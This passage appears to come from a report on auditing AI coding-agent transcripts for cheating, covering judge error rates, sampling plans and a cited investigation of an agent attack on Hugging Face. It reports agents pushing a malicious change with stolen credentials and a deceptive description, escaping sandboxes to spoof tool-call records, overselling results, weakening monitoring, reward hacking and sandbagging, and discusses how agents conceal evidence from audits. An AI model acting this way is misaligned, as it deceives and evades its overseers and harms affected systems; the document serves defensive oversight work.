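An error of one percentage point matters little if 20% of the transcripts contain cheating, but it can double an estimate of 1% or reduce it to zero. To measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within about one point, people would have to label roughly 1,800 clean transcripts, which is almost the whole project. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless when cases are as rare as about one in a thousand.

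*Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that when a judge misses most defects, a reported rate near zero gives no information about the true rate. The judge it examined had a detection rate of only about 20% and reported no defects in one set of conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the detection rate is close to the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

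The error rates also have to come from the billing team's own transcripts, not from MALT. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends estimating the error rates on a random sample drawn the same way as the sample that produced the flagged share. Otherwise the correction can be wrong. For example, it will be wrong if the auditor makes more errors on long transcripts and people labelled mostly short ones.

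Zhang's study used language-model judges to check real coding sessions for agents that oversold their success or weakened monitoring or review without permission. In a public collection of sessions, the judges flagged severe overselling in 1.8% and severe weakening of monitoring or review in 1.9%. These rates are so low that if the judges wrongly flagged even 1% of clean sessions for each behaviour, about half of the flagged cases would be false alarms.

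But in sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, the same judges flagged only 0.1% for overselling and 0.0% for evasion. Each figure comes from more than 3,600 sessions, and a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate should have flagged about 36 of them. So false alarms probably explain little of the 2%, unless the public sessions are harder to judge.

### How agents analysed 1,300 transcripts

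The largest published audit of this kind is Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They had six days at OpenAI, over three visits.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of subagents. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. The analysis cost about $400,000 in credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators couldn't check all of those pages either, so they tested samples and looked up selected passages in the original transcripts.

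They found several kinds of error:

- One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- A classifier that searched for altered transcripts missed several, including one from the agent that started the message board.

The most worrying problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

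A transcript contains the agent's own justifications for its steps, which could be why a model reading the transcript tends to accept those justifications. The billing team could reduce the risk by having one model list the agent's actions without the justifications and another compare that list with the rules. This remedy is untested on this problem. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by changing their prompts.

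The model that did the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, also had a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without it.

### When the transcript is wrong

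An audit depends on the transcript showing what happened. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents altered the record of a tool call. They broke out of their isolated environment and replaced part of the system that runs commands, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead.

The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, and the setup steps were still visible earlier in the transcript. More careful alterations would have been harder to find, so 96 is a minimum.

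They also checked whether the collection was complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, though, so they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

The billing team can do the same with file changes. A program picks 100 changes at random from the project's history and looks for the tool call that made each one. If a change has no matching call, the transcript is incomplete or someone altered it. The system that records tool calls should run on a separate machine that workers can't reach, for the same reason as the acceptance tests.

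### Dividing 100 hours of reading

Suppose the company can spare 100 hours, enough for 500 transcripts at 12 minutes each. One way to divide them is:

| What people read | Transcripts | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | 119 | 24 | Find the cheats that the auditor caught |
| A random sample of unflagged transcripts | 300 | 60 | Find out what the auditor misses |
| Disagreements between the tests and the judge | 81 | 16 | Find faulty tests and unclear criteria |

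Reading every alarm turns up about 20 cheats in 24 hours. It also removes the false alarms from the count, so the team doesn't need to know the false-alarm rate. The number of cheats among the 1,881 unflagged transcripts remains uncertain, and only the random sample can measure it.

The disagreements that remain after the reruns and the stronger judge described earlier get the fewest hours because one correction often settles many of them.

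Most of the random sample will be clean, and people may feel that they are wasting 60 hours. What a clean sample proves depends on its size. If a share q of the transcripts contain cheating, the chance that n random ones are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3 ÷ n, which gives the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence:

| Clean transcripts read | Highest plausible rate | Missed cheats among 1,881 |
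|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Up to 188 |
| 100 | 3% | Up to 56 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 19 |

So even if all 300 sampled transcripts are clean, the auditor could still have missed 19 cheats, nearly as many as it found. The sample is more useful for detecting a bad auditor. If the auditor caught only half of the 20 cheats, the other 10 would be among the unflagged transcripts, and a sample of 300 would have an 82% chance of including at least one.

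These figures assume that readers recognise every cheat they see. If they recognise only 80%, 300 readings give as much evidence as 240 perfect ones, and the highest plausible rate of cheating is 1.25%. The team can measure the share of cheats that readers recognise by mixing a few known cheats into the sample without telling the readers.

A random sample is a poor way to find a single disastrous event. If one worker deleted live customer records and the auditor missed it, a sample of 300 would have only a 16% chance of including that worker's transcript. A program can search all 2,000 transcripts for commands that touch the live database. METR found some of its examples with similarly simple searches for abnormal scores and for words such as "exploit" and "hack". It also used model auditors in its evaluation of GPT-5, but they missed some obvious cheats that other methods found.

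With 20 hours instead of 100, people should probably start with the highest-scoring alarms and spend the remaining time on a small random sample. A trial audit by Anthropic with three saboteur models supports reading high-scoring transcripts even when the automated auditor's report looks reassuring. The auditor alone caught only one saboteur. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

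Whatever the split, the team should report the number of cheats it confirms as a lower bound on the total. The UK AI Security Institute presented the cheating rates described earlier for five models as lower bounds. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and ran it on known examples to estimate how many cheats the monitor missed.

### Can random audits deter cheating?

Audits could also prevent cheating if agents learn that it doesn't pay. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, work out when this is possible for an idealised agent that weighs rewards against the risk of getting caught. Rare audits can deter every such agent under three conditions:

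- The evidence survives the agent's attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't find out in advance whether it will face an audit.
- The penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward.

The last condition matters most on impossible tasks. Suppose a worker in training scores 1 for passing and 0 for stopping, and an audit covers 15% of runs and catches 98% of the cheats in them. Each cheat then has a 14.7% chance of being caught. If a caught cheat just scores 0, cheating scores 0.85 on average, which is better than stopping. If a caught cheat scores −6, the average falls to −0.03, and stopping becomes slightly better. A smaller penalty is enough if stopping also earns some credit.

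Gans and Holden argue that the Hugging Face agents had little to lose, because the worst they expected was disqualification, which many believed they had already earned. The scoring method was also fixed in advance, which made it worth investigating.

However, tougher audits can backfire. In the model, agents that still cheat put more effort into hiding it, so the share that auditors catch can fall. If an agent can erase the evidence easily enough, no penalty works.

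Gans and Holden caution that a nominal penalty does not necessarily change what an agent prefers. If the billing company penalizes cheating during training, a person should confirm each cheat first, since most alarms are false. Like any other training score, the penalty should also not be based on the agent's written reasoning.

### As written reasoning becomes less informative

Auditors get some of their best evidence from agents' written reasoning, and that evidence is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute tests new models before release and tracks the properties that make them possible to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

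OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers similar evidence. It found that better basic training and some design changes made models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make them better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

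The loss won't affect every audit equally. When METR hid the reasoning from its auditors, they detected reward hacking about as well, though METR had few examples to test this on. Auditors can still see a cheat such as the altered clock in the code. They got worse at detecting sandbagging, because an agent that deliberately does poor work may leave no other sign of its intention.

The billing team can measure how much its auditor depends on the worker model's written reasoning by running the auditor on the labelled transcripts twice, once with the reasoning and once without. If detection falls from 98% to 60% without the reasoning, a worker model that writes less of it down could hide eight of the 20 cheats. Nobody would notice the change in the number of alarms, which would drop from 119 to 111.
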